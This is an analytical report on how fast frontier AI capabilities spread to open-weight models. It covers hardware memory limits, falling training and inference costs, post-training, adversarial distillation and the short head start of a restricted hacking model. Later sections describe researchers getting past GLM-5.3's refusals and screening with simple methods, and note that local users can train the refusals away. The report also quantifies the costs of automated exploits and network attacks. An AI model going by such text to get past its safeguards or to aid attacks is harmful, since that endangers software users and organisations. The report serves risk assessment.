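Anyone can download Kimi K3, but few people own a computer that can run it at a useful speed. The main obstacle is memory, because the computer needs quick access to all the parameters. Developers usually train with 16 bits per parameter, and many then round to 4 bits, or half a byte, which loses a little accuracy. Rounding also requires storing some extra numbers, so Epoch AI uses an average of 0.54 bytes per parameter. The table applies that figure to four open models.

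| Model | Parameters | Memory for parameters | Smallest practical hardware | Lag behind frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 1,500 GB | Server with eight data-centre chips | 4.4 months |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, April 2026 | 35 billion | 19 GB | One top gaming card | 12 months |
| Gemma 4 31B, April 2026 | 31 billion | 17 GB | One top gaming card | 15.5 months |
| Gemma 4 E4B, April 2026 | About 4 billion | 2.2 GB | Phone | 23 months, on one coding test |

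In the September data, each of the first three lags is the time from the release of the first closed model that outscored the open model on the Epoch index to the open model's release.

NVIDIA's RTX 5090, the top gaming card in 2025, has 32 GB of memory and cost under $2,500. Holding Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* in memory would take 47 of them, or about $118,000 in cards alone, and the model would run slowly because data would have to travel between so many machines. The model's page lists a Dell server with NVIDIA B300 chips as compatible. Eight of those chips have about 2,300 GB of memory in total, and such servers cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

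Kimi K3 uses a design called mixture of experts, which saves a lot of computation but very little memory. It splits its parameters into 896 groups, called experts, and uses only 16 of them for each token, or piece of a word. Moonshot AI says 104 billion parameters are active at any moment, less than 4% of the total. But the next token may need different experts, so the computer has to keep them all available.

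Someone without such a server could leave the parameters on a fast solid-state drive and load each expert when it is needed. Each token requires reading about 56 GB of parameters, which takes eight seconds at 7 GB a second. Reasoning models can average 20,000 tokens per answer, so one answer would take almost two days. Keeping the most used experts in faster memory would help, but the model would still be too slow to use comfortably.

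The practical route for most people is to rent a suitable server by the hour. A company, a university or a criminal with a stolen credit card can do this, but the hosting company can refuse or report a customer. People who run a model on their own hardware don't face that check.

#### A gaming card

A card must hold more than the parameters. It also needs a cache, in which the model keeps its working notes on the text so far, and some space for the software that runs it. Epoch AI assumes 6.6 GB of cache for a text of 8,000 tokens and 2 GB for the software. (These figures, and the ones below, are in the slightly larger binary gigabytes that computers count in, so the RTX 5090's 32 GB become 29.8.)

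A model with 32 billion parameters takes 16.1 GB, and the total memory needed is 24.7 GB. That fits on an RTX 5090 but not on the older RTX 4090, which has 22.4 GB. The largest model that fits has about 27 billion parameters on the RTX 4090 and 40 billion on the RTX 5090. With answers of 20,000 tokens, the cache grows to about 15 GB and the limit on the RTX 5090 drops to roughly 25 billion parameters.

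In August 2025, Epoch AI compared the best models under these limits with the frontier. It fitted a trend line to each group and measured the average distance between the lines. The small models were 6.3 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index and a little over 7 months behind on two tests of knowledge and reasoning. They were 12.4 months behind on LM Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. Epoch AI warned that small models may be tuned to particular tests, so the lag in real use could be somewhat longer.

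Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) concludes that any frontier capability is likely to be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year. This looks slightly optimistic given newer scores. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B scores 145.0 on the Epoch index, a level the frontier passed with o3 almost exactly a year earlier. Google's Gemma 4 31B scores 142.4, a level the frontier passed in December 2024, more than 15 months earlier.

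These two models don't prove that the lag has grown since August 2025, because the index differs from the four measures used then. Qwen's score is also uncertain by about three points either way, and its lag would be about eight months under the lenient 5% rule. But a one-year lag is a safer planning assumption than six months for models that one person can run at home, where no hosting company can see how they are used.

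#### A phone or a drone

The only evidence for phones is a blog post by Tunguz, an investor, who writes that Google's Gemma 4 E4B runs entirely on a phone and matches OpenAI's GPT-4o, which came out 23 months earlier. Running it on a phone is plausible, since its 2.2 GB of parameters fit in a recent phone's memory. But the comparison is based on HumanEval, an old set of short programming exercises on which small models now do well. GPT-4o could also discuss images and stored far more facts than a model of 4 billion parameters can, so the lag in general ability is probably longer than 23 months.

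Tunguz also claims a 450-fold reduction in parameters, which implies that GPT-4o had about 1.8 trillion, a number OpenAI has never published. The post also claims that a laptop can match the frontier after three to four months. That lag is consistent with the largest open models, but they are too big to run on a laptop.

A drone's computer has about as much memory as a phone. The Jetson Orin NX on the Delft racing drone comes with 8 or 16 GB, which the model would have to share with the camera software. Speed is a tighter limit than memory capacity. The module can read about 100 GB a second, so a model that has to read 2.2 GB for every token produces at most about 46 tokens a second. A short answer of 15 tokens takes a third of a second, during which a drone flying at 25 metres per second covers 8 metres. The model also has to process the image before it can start answering, which adds to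 the delay.

That is far too slow for terminal guidance, which corrects the drone's course with every new camera frame. The small networks in a $50 to $100 module will still handle that. A language model on board would be useful only for slower decisions, such as whether a vehicle in view fits a written description, where a mistake is more serious than a wrong line of code.

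## Why does a given level of AI capability become cheap?

Developers pay to train an AI model, and users pay for computation every time it runs. Both costs fall quickly for a given level of capability. Recent estimates are that the computation needed for training drops about sixfold a year and the price of running a model drops five- to tenfold. Better chips explain a small part of this, and better methods explain most of the rest. Developers who are behind can also train an existing model further or train on a rival model's answers, which helps explain why the best open-weight models trail the frontier by only about six months.

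### Better chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computation per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.3 each year. Pilz and colleagues cite an older estimate that it doubles every two years, or grows by a factor of 1.4 each year. At these rates, repeating a $100 million training run a year later with the same methods on newer chips would cost $71 million to $77 million, and the cost would fall tenfold in seven to nine years.

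Chips that work with shorter, less precise numbers have added up to another factor of ten. That gain is hard to repeat, because numbers that are too short make the model inaccurate.

### Training with less computation

Many changes have reduced the computation needed for training, including cleaner training text and designs such as mixture of experts. Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured the combined effect for image recognition in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. Training a network to AlexNet's accuracy took 44 times less computation in 2019 than in 2012. The computation required halved every 16 months, while the original Moore's law would have made chips only 11 times more efficient over the same period.

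The efficiency of language models has improved faster. If it triples each year, as one estimate suggests, a model that needed 10,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips in 2022 would need only about 1,000 in 2024. An inspector who watched only the largest data centres would soon miss such a project.

Measuring this for the newest models is difficult because developers improve their methods and increase their computation at the same time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) separates the two effects. It puts 179 models on one capability scale, an early form of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and assumes that a model's capability is *C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*. *F* is the training computation, *k* is how much capability extra computation adds, and *b* is the quality of the methods.

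The average *k* is 0.168, based on comparisons of different-sized models that Meta trained with the same recipe in three generations of its Llama family. Among frontier models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed to reach the same *C* falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

The result depends heavily on *k*. The Llama 2 models alone give a fourfold saving, the Llama 3.1 models give twentyfold, and the full range runs from 1 (no saving) to 50. Ho and colleagues get about ninefold when they follow the models with the best methods instead of the most capable ones. Sixfold is a reasonable central figure, but the true rate could easily be half or double that.

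### Matching a $100 million model

If better methods cut training costs sixfold a year and better chips cut them by a factor of 1.3, the cost of matching a given model falls 7.8-fold a year. The table starts from a $100 million training run and combines the same chip improvement with three estimates of the savings from methods.

| Time since the original run | Methods save 3-fold a year | Methods save 6-fold a year | Methods save 9-fold a year |
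|---|---|---|---|
| One year | $26 million | $13 million | $8.5 million |
| Two years | $6.6 million | $1.6 million | $730,000 |
| Three years | $1.7 million | $210,000 | $62,000 |

Actual prices from earlier years fit the slowest column best. Pilz and colleagues report that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of almost fourfold a year. Two years after GPT-3, Mosaic offered to match it for a tenth of the price, a fall of about threefold a year. Neither case relied much on the post-training or copying that followers use now, so costs may well be falling faster today. Someone planning for the spread of a dangerous capability should probably use the middle column.

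The one-year figures are much more reliable than the three-year ones. After three years at the central rate, the new run uses about 216 times less computation than the original. Ho and colleagues assume that better methods reduce computation by the same proportion in small runs as in large ones, but they did not have enough data to test this. Some methods probably help only at large scale, and a much smaller model can store fewer facts. At the extremes of their range, matching the $100 million model after three years would cost from $46 million down to about $360, and the lower figure is plainly absurd.

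The table also covers only the final training run. A follower must pay for failed experiments, data and staff too, and Pilz and colleagues stress that large training runs need talented researchers. Employing two experienced engineers for a year can easily cost more than $210,000 worth of computation. Once computation is that cheap, most of the bill is wages, which don't fall sixfold a year.

### Old capabilities spread while the richest reach new ones

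As costs fall, more developers can afford a given capability, which Pilz and colleagues describe as the access effect. At the central rate, a company with $10 million could match the $100 million model after about 13 months, and a research group with $100,000 could do so after about three years and four months.

On Ho and colleagues' scale, the frontier has risen by 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. By the time the research group has its model, the frontier has advanced by more than three times that amount.

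Better methods give every developer more capability for the same budget (the performance effect), but they explain only about 0.3 of those 0.55 units. The rest comes from extra computation, which by the same equation has to grow about 4.5-fold a year, and few developers can pay for that. A developer that starts level with the leader and keeps its computation constant would be about five and a half months behind after a year and eleven months behind after two. So the richest developers tend to reach each new capability first, including the dangerous ones, even as older capabilities become affordable to almost anyone.

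AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, is an exception because it needed about a thousandth of the computation used to train GPT-3. Pilz and colleagues warn that similar specialised models could help people develop biological weapons without a large budget, so a small group might be the first to build such a model.

New methods also don't reach everyone at once. OpenAI published the design, data and algorithms behind GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues think these advances now spread mainly when employees change companies. Developers who have to rediscover them will see costs fall more slowly than the table suggests.

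Falling costs can still explain much of the measured lag. At the central rate, the cost of matching a model falls about 2.8-fold in six months, so a follower with a little over a third of the leader's budget could catch up in that time through efficiency alone. A follower with less money would need a shortcut to catch up as quickly.

### More training for an old model

One shortcut is to keep the expensive part of an old model, the base model, which developers train to predict text in a single very large run. The technical report *GLM-5* (2026), on a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, gives the size of this run as 27 trillion tokens. GLM-5 then went through post-training, a sequence of reinforcement learning stages that covered reasoning, then long jobs with software tools, then general use. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success.

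On 14 August 2026 Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which uses the same base model as GLM-5.2. Z.ai writes on the download page, *GLM-5.3*, that "every gain comes from post-training". Caixin's *Z.AI Pushes AI Model With Coding Edge to Rival Anthropic, Open AI* (2026) reports that the company scaled up post-training instead of building a larger base model. The table compares the two models on the same tests.

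| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Long command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 3.0) | 4.6% | 28.3% |
| Very long programming jobs (SWE-Marathon) | 19.4% | 42.5% |
| Changes to existing software (DeepSWE) | 46.2% | 66.9% |
| Hard exam questions, with tools (Humanity's Last Exam) | 54.7% | 62.5% |

The gains from post-training are largest on long tasks, where small errors add up. If a task takes 20 steps and one mistake ruins it, raising a model's accuracy on each step from 86% to 94% raises the share of such tasks it finishes from about 5% to 29%. Post-training can therefore turn a model that nearly always fails into a useful one without teaching it much new. GLM-5.3's scores on hacking tests also rose sharply.

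Z.ai ran most of these tests itself, but Artificial Analysis also found a large gain. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index in June, when the best closed model scored 60. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, GLM-5.3 reached 60 in August. So after about two months of extra work on an unchanged base, Z.ai matched the best closed model's June score.

凤凰网's *智谱正式发布GLM-5.3* (2026), a Chinese news report on the launch, says that Z.ai used tens of times more long-task training environments than before and believes it may be far from the limit of what this base model can do. Developers usually test a model for dangerous capabilities before its release, but those tests only measure what it can do at that time, and someone may later make it much more capable. If the parameters are public, people other than the original developer can do this, and there is no later release at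 which anyone could stop them.

Training a model like GLM-5.3 further is easier for organisations with money. It has 753 billion parameters, and post-training at Z.ai's scale needs many thousands of realistic tasks and the chips to run them. Z.ai's download page lists 37 compressed versions of the model but only three that somebody has trained further. Most people who modify such a model seem to want it to fit on their hardware. A government or a large company could modify it much more extensively.

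### Copying a rival's answers

Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, reduces the number of attempts needed to find good answers. Suppose a weak model solves a certain kind of problem once in a thousand attempts. Training it on its own successes would take about a thousand attempts for each correct solution. If a stronger model solves the problem half the time, it needs only about two attempts, and the developer can train the weak model on each solution repeatedly.

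The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, distinguishes authorised distillation, which a company does with its own models or under a licence, from adversarial distillation. Authorised distillation is common. The legal status of adversarial distillation is less clear. Distillation is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competitors.

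AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reprints a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. One paper shows how little data a project may need. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University further trained one of Alibaba's Qwen models on 10,750 examples, built from about 5,000 answers that they selected from OpenAI's o1 and translated with another OpenAI model. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction is being able to reuse the results of one expensive query.

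In a joint advisory in September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The companies are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies say they have extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, using proxies and shared subscriptions to get around access rules. They also say distillation is the core of the companies' strategy and makes development much faster and less expensive.

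American developers had made similar accusations earlier. According to Just Security, Anthropic said in February that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

According to an American official, Chinese officials at talks in Chengdu in July called distillation a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments. TechRadar reports that the Chinese embassy in Washington had denied earlier accusations, saying that Beijing attaches great importance to protecting intellectual property.

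The more important disagreement for diffusion is over how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. An American official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and each side has an interest in the answer it gave.

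Distillation probably supplies too little text to replace the base model. If each of the 16 million exchanges with Claude contained 2,000 tokens, the total would be 32 billion, about 0.1% of the text used to train GLM-5's base model. But post-training needs far less data, so a well-chosen set of that size could matter a great deal there. At $10 per million tokens, it would cost only $320,000.

Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their sixfold estimate, so it is evidence that costs would fall quickly even without distillation. However, they could exclude only the models they knew were distilled, and a company that breaks a rival's terms of use by distilling its model is unlikely to disclose it.

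GLM-5.3 doesn't settle the question either. Z.ai attributes the model's gains to more training tasks and longer training, but Z.ai is one of the six accused companies. Distillation is also a form of post-training, so even if all the gains came from post-training, some could still have come from Claude.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers better evidence for the American view. Moonshot's Kimi K3 nearly matches the leading models on general tests but is far behind on hacking. Training on Claude's answers could explain this gap, because Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests and the answers would therefore contain few examples of that skill. But Moonshot may instead have spent less effort on hacking. GLM-5.3 overtook Kimi K3 on hacking tests within weeks, so the lack of answers to copy did not hold Chinese developers back for long.

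Calling distillation the "main reason" therefore looks too strong. It probably helps followers copy the newest skills some months sooner, while cheaper training and better engineering would have brought them to older levels without it. Developers also can't copy answers from a model they can't access. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, argued that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as American companies get better at detecting the practice, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The Shanghai researchers also worried that heavy reliance on distillation would leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

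### Paying for every use

Someone who downloads a model pays to run it but not to train it. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) tracked the cost of running models from April 2024 to October 2025 by multiplying the cheapest available price per token by the number of tokens each model used on a whole benchmark. Price per token alone would be misleading, because a model that reasons at length can be expensive per answer even if its tokens are cheap.

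Gundlach and colleagues estimated how the price of models with the same score changes over time. Among the models that offered the best value, it fell five- to tenfold a year. Across all models, it fell a little more than half as fast. They attribute about a threefold annual fall to better methods, and the rest to cheaper chips and competition between sellers. For programming tasks they had only 21 prices, too few to rule out the possibility that there was no progress.

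Prices fell much faster at high levels of performance. On a test of graduate-level science questions, the price for the best-scoring group fell 31-fold a year, while the price for the lowest-scoring group fell 1.7-fold. The first model to reach a new level is often large and inefficient, and later developers find ways to get the same result with fewer resources. The price of an older capability has less room to fall. A high price when a capability is first demonstrated is therefore a poor guide to its price a year later.

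Models can also get cheaper by using fewer tokens. In Z.ai's own programming test, GLM-5.3 solved 31.4% of tasks using about 50,000 tokens per task, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 solved 29.5% using about 120,000. At Z.ai's listed price of $4.40 per million output tokens, 50,000 tokens cost 22 cents.

Capabilities that need a lot of computation each time they are used stay expensive for longer. Gundlach and colleagues found that even as the price of reaching a given score fell, the total cost of running a benchmark stayed flat or rose, because newer models are larger and reason for longer. Some models cost thousands of dollars to run through a single programming benchmark. More reasoning makes a model more capable, so developers often first reach a new level of capability by spending heavily on each answer.

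The cost of an attack protects people less if the attacker doesn't have to pay it again for each victim. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working exploits for about $1,000 each. Each exploit works against everyone who has not yet updated, so an attacker pays once to reach many victims. At Gundlach and colleagues' rates of price decline, an exploit would cost $100 to $200 within a year.

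Costs add up when a model has to adapt an attack to each company's network. In a test by British and American government institutes, each attempt to break into a simulated company network had a limit of 100 million tokens. At GLM-5.3's prices, that many tokens cost from $26 if they are all text the model has already stored to $440 if the model writes them all. One such attempt on each of a thousand companies would cost $26,000 to $440,000, which would matter to a lone criminal but hardly to a state.

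Extra computation can also make up for a weaker model. In Z.ai's tests on 869 exploit tasks, Kimi K3 solved 36 with a two-hour limit and 70 with a six-hour limit. A capability can therefore reach people who can pay for more computation before it reaches everyone else, even when they all download the same model.

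## How long did the head start in AI hacking last?

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so capable at hacking that the company shared it only with selected defenders. Four and a half months later, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which nearly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits, the methods that use a software flaw to gain unauthorised control. The lead lasted longer on long, multi-step attacks, where open models had probably not caught up by late October.

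### A model for selected defenders

In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) call Mythos Preview the first AI model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. Anthropic, where they work, expected other developers' models to gain the same ability, so it released Mythos Preview only through Project Glasswing, a programme for trusted defenders with up to $100 million in AI usage credits. Participants included Mozilla, Amazon Web Services, Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks.

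A rival closed model caught up on some tests within weeks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated network attacks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. It did so in two of ten attempts. It also solved 71.4% of AISI's expert-level tasks, a higher share than Mythos Preview did, according to *AISI Evaluates OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

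Some early comparisons made Mythos Preview look weaker than it was. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), testers had sometimes used an early version, about as good as GPT-5.5, instead of the much stronger one that defenders received in April. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into an index, on which the April version was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead.

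GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview were close at solving hacking puzzles but not at building exploits. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), GPT-5.5 solved 70.5% of a set of puzzles and Mythos Preview solved 65.6%. In the same report, Mythos Preview scored 57.2% and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7% on ExploitBench, a test in which a model tries to build an exploit for a known flaw and earns partial credit for progress.

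### Finding a flaw and building an exploit

An attacker has to find a flaw and then build an exploit for it. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was a large advance in building exploits. Epoch AI could not tell how much better the model was at finding flaws, because Glasswing also brought a surge in spending on looking for them.

Earlier models were already good at finding flaws. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the number of high-severity Firefox flaws it fixed in 2025. The start-up AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. But recognising a known flaw is much easier than finding an unknown one in a large program.

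Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a data-transfer library that many other programs use, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. But curl is among the most heavily checked programs, and several AI tools had reportedly already scanned it, so there may have been little left to find.

Open models were closest to the frontier at finding flaws and investigating incidents. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found GLM-5.2 level with leading American models at these tasks. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, ten weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The companies probably compared it with models on general sale, such as Claude Opus 4.8, because Mythos Preview was not generally available.

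Mythos Preview saved defenders time. It raised fewer false alarms, partly because it could check that a flaw was real by building an exploit for it, and it was better at judging which flaws were serious.

The restriction therefore mostly limited attackers, who can do little with a flaw until someone has built an exploit for it. Defenders can fix a flaw without an exploit, and companies outside Glasswing could still search their own code with models that were almost as good at finding flaws.

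### Open models in June and July

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months in its internal tests of models released between January and September 2025.

The shorter lag comes from a set of 70 narrow tasks, which AISI sorted by the experience a person would need. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background but little hacking knowledge, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner and eight an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at every task. At all four levels, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models from four months earlier, Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

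The longer lag comes from a test on a simulated company network with about 20 machines. An attack on it takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going.

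DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse on the simulated network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the best hacking model even at the time. DeepSeek's lag on this test was therefore more than seven months, and the top of AISI's range applies only to the best open model. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

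Open models were much cheaper to run. AISI used advertised prices to compare costs on the tasks that both models in a pair solved every time.

| Open model | Cost per task | Closed model at a similar level | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | $6.12 | Claude Opus 4.6 | $15.17 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $0.28 | Claude Opus 4.5 | $12.50 |

A full attempt on the simulated network, capped at 100 million tokens, cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could therefore make 71 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts help only if the model sometimes gets past the step where it usually stops.

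Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, and UK AISI and CAISI tested it before the company released its parameters. On ExploitBench, which uses 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, Kimi K3 built no complete exploit, while the best closed models built 20 on average. Kimi K3 still scored 32%, up from 24% for GLM-5.2, because the test divides each task into 16 stages and gives credit for each. An open model's score can therefore rise for months without the model producing anything that gives an attacker control. Kimi K3 may still be able to build an exploit occasionally, but a model that succeeded more than 7% of the time would very probably have built at least one in this test.

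Kimi K3 did better on the simulated network, reaching step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it six and seven times. One success in ten is weak evidence of the true success rate, since a model with a 2% rate would get that result about as often as a model with a 30% rate. But in early April, only Mythos Preview had completed the attack.

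The simulation is easier than a real break-in because the model starts with access to the network, the designers built in a working attack path, and nobody is defending the network. The two institutes concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone has given it a way in.

### GLM-5.3 arrives

Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 on hacking tasks to make it better at finding flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. Z.ai announced the model on 14 August and said it would hold back the parameters for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards. Until then, only selected security partners could use the model, in controlled environments. Z.ai published the parameters on 25 August, after eleven days. By 2 September, users had downloaded the model 94,403 times and a smaller version 441,348 times, according to the Italian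 IT company noze.

Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as an alternative to Anthropic's approach. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that the company argued that open-source software developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools, not just a few companies with closed models. The argument has some merit. Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after safeguards on leading American models had stopped them from helping.

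GLM-5.3's safeguards did not work well. Z.ai had trained it to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen requests, but Fasano and colleagues got past these safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts with simple methods. None of those methods worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports a similar result from an outside AI security company, Irregular, which found that GLM-5.3 refused none of its offensive tasks. Anyone who runs the model on their own computers can also leave out the screening and train away the refusals.

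This makes the usual comparisons with closed models less reassuring. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the extra safeguards on American models before testing them, which a criminal cannot do. So for someone whose requests OpenAI and Anthropic would block, GLM-5.3 may have been the best hacking model available, even if it was months behind in official tests.

GLM-5.3 is much better than its predecessor at building exploits, though testers disagree on how much. Its ability more than tripled in Z.ai's own tests. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that it more than doubled, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

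Kimi K3 solved 36 of the 869 exploit tasks within two hours, and GLM-5.3 solved 105. Z.ai's table lists 216 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 181 for Anthropic's Fable 5, but Z.ai did not measure those two itself. If the figures are comparable, GLM-5.3 solved about half as many tasks as the best closed models on sale that month.

### Has any open model reached the Mythos Preview level?

In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 12% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 14%, which is a near match. Each model would need more than 2,000 attempts before a two-point difference clearly exceeded chance. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in making a free Chinese rival look dangerous, which would push GLM-5.3's score up, and in keeping its own model ahead, which would push it down.

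Anthropic announced Mythos Preview 4.6 months before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's parameters. If GLM-5.3 was more than 4.6 months behind the frontier when it came out, it had not reached the level of Mythos Preview.

The two available estimates of the lag fall on opposite sides of that line. CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open model for hacking in September, about four months behind the leading American systems. That puts it at the level of April, when both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared. In October Barry found a lag of six to seven months on Epoch AI's hacking index. Counting back from GLM-5.3's release, that puts it at the level of late January to late February, when Opus 4.6 was among the best. (Counted back from October, the same lag ends around the announcement of Mythos Preview.)

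Part of the disagreement may come from how suddenly the frontier moved in April. Suppose an open model is much better than Opus 4.6 but slightly worse than Mythos Preview. Dating it by the last closed model it matched gives the date of Opus 4.6, in February. Dating it by a smooth trend line through the closed models gives a date between those of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. CAISI uses such a line, so its estimate could be shorter than Epoch AI's even if they agreed about how good GLM-5.3 was.

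The gap is clearer on long attacks. In October Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 had completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result it had recorded for an open model. In one of Irregular's earlier tests, Mythos Preview completed 29.2% of its attempts. If the scenarios were the same and each got the same number of attempts, GLM-5.3 completed at most 23% of its attempts, because it never succeeded on the other ten scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a similar test.

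The length of the head start therefore depends on which event ends it.

| Event that ends the head start | Date | Time since 7 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Another closed model completes AISI's network attack (GPT-5.5) | By 1 May | Under 1 month |
| An open model completes it once in ten attempts (Kimi K3) | Model announced 16 July | 3.3 months |
| An open model nearly matches Mythos Preview at building exploits (GLM-5.3) | Parameters published 25 August | 4.6 months |
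| An open model matches it on long attacks | Probably not by late October | More than 6 months |

AISI had warned in July that its estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag for open models did not predict whether they would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made. GLM-5.3 came close to repeating that jump in building exploits within four to seven months.

The next strong open model may not narrow the gap further. Moonshot said in October that it had reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company measured how well the model wrote working exploits, weakened that skill and promised to publish the parameters by 4 November. Others may be able to restore the skill. GLM-5.3's gains came from further training on an unchanged base model, and someone with enough chips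 and suitable tasks could try the same on Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Defenders with access to the best closed models also had newer ones by then. In June, Anthropic released Mythos 5, which was modestly better than Mythos Preview on hacking benchmarks. In November, it released Mythos 5.2, which the company says is better at finding flaws (Kovacs 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*).

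### What defenders did with the time

Defenders knew the head start would be short. On 23 June, *'Act now'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported a warning from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, that AI models specialised for cyber attacks were only months away. GLM-5.3's parameters came out nine weeks later.

Glasswing's participants used the time to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 Firefox security bugs in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the increase both to more capable models and to its engineers' better methods of steering them and filtering out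 false reports.

Other organisations saw a similar surge. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws that 21 large organisations disclosed each month. The total was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. In June it reached about 1,500, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Mythos Preview (Epoch AI, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Higher spending could explain part of the increase, since Glasswing paid for a great deal of searching and OpenAI ran a similar programme called Daybreak.

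In August, Z.ai said its models had also found more than 2,400 software flaws, over 1,000 of them high-severity or critical. It said some were in the Linux operating system and in widely used VMware and Apache software. It also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. Someone still has to check each report and write a fix.

### When the fix helps the attacker

A fix protects only the people who have installed it, and publishing it can show attackers where the flaw is. Specialists call the time between a fix's publication and its installation the patch gap. Defenders used to have some time to install fixes, because turning a fix into an exploit took skilled people days or weeks. A 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant found that 16 of 25 such flaws took a month or more to exploit.

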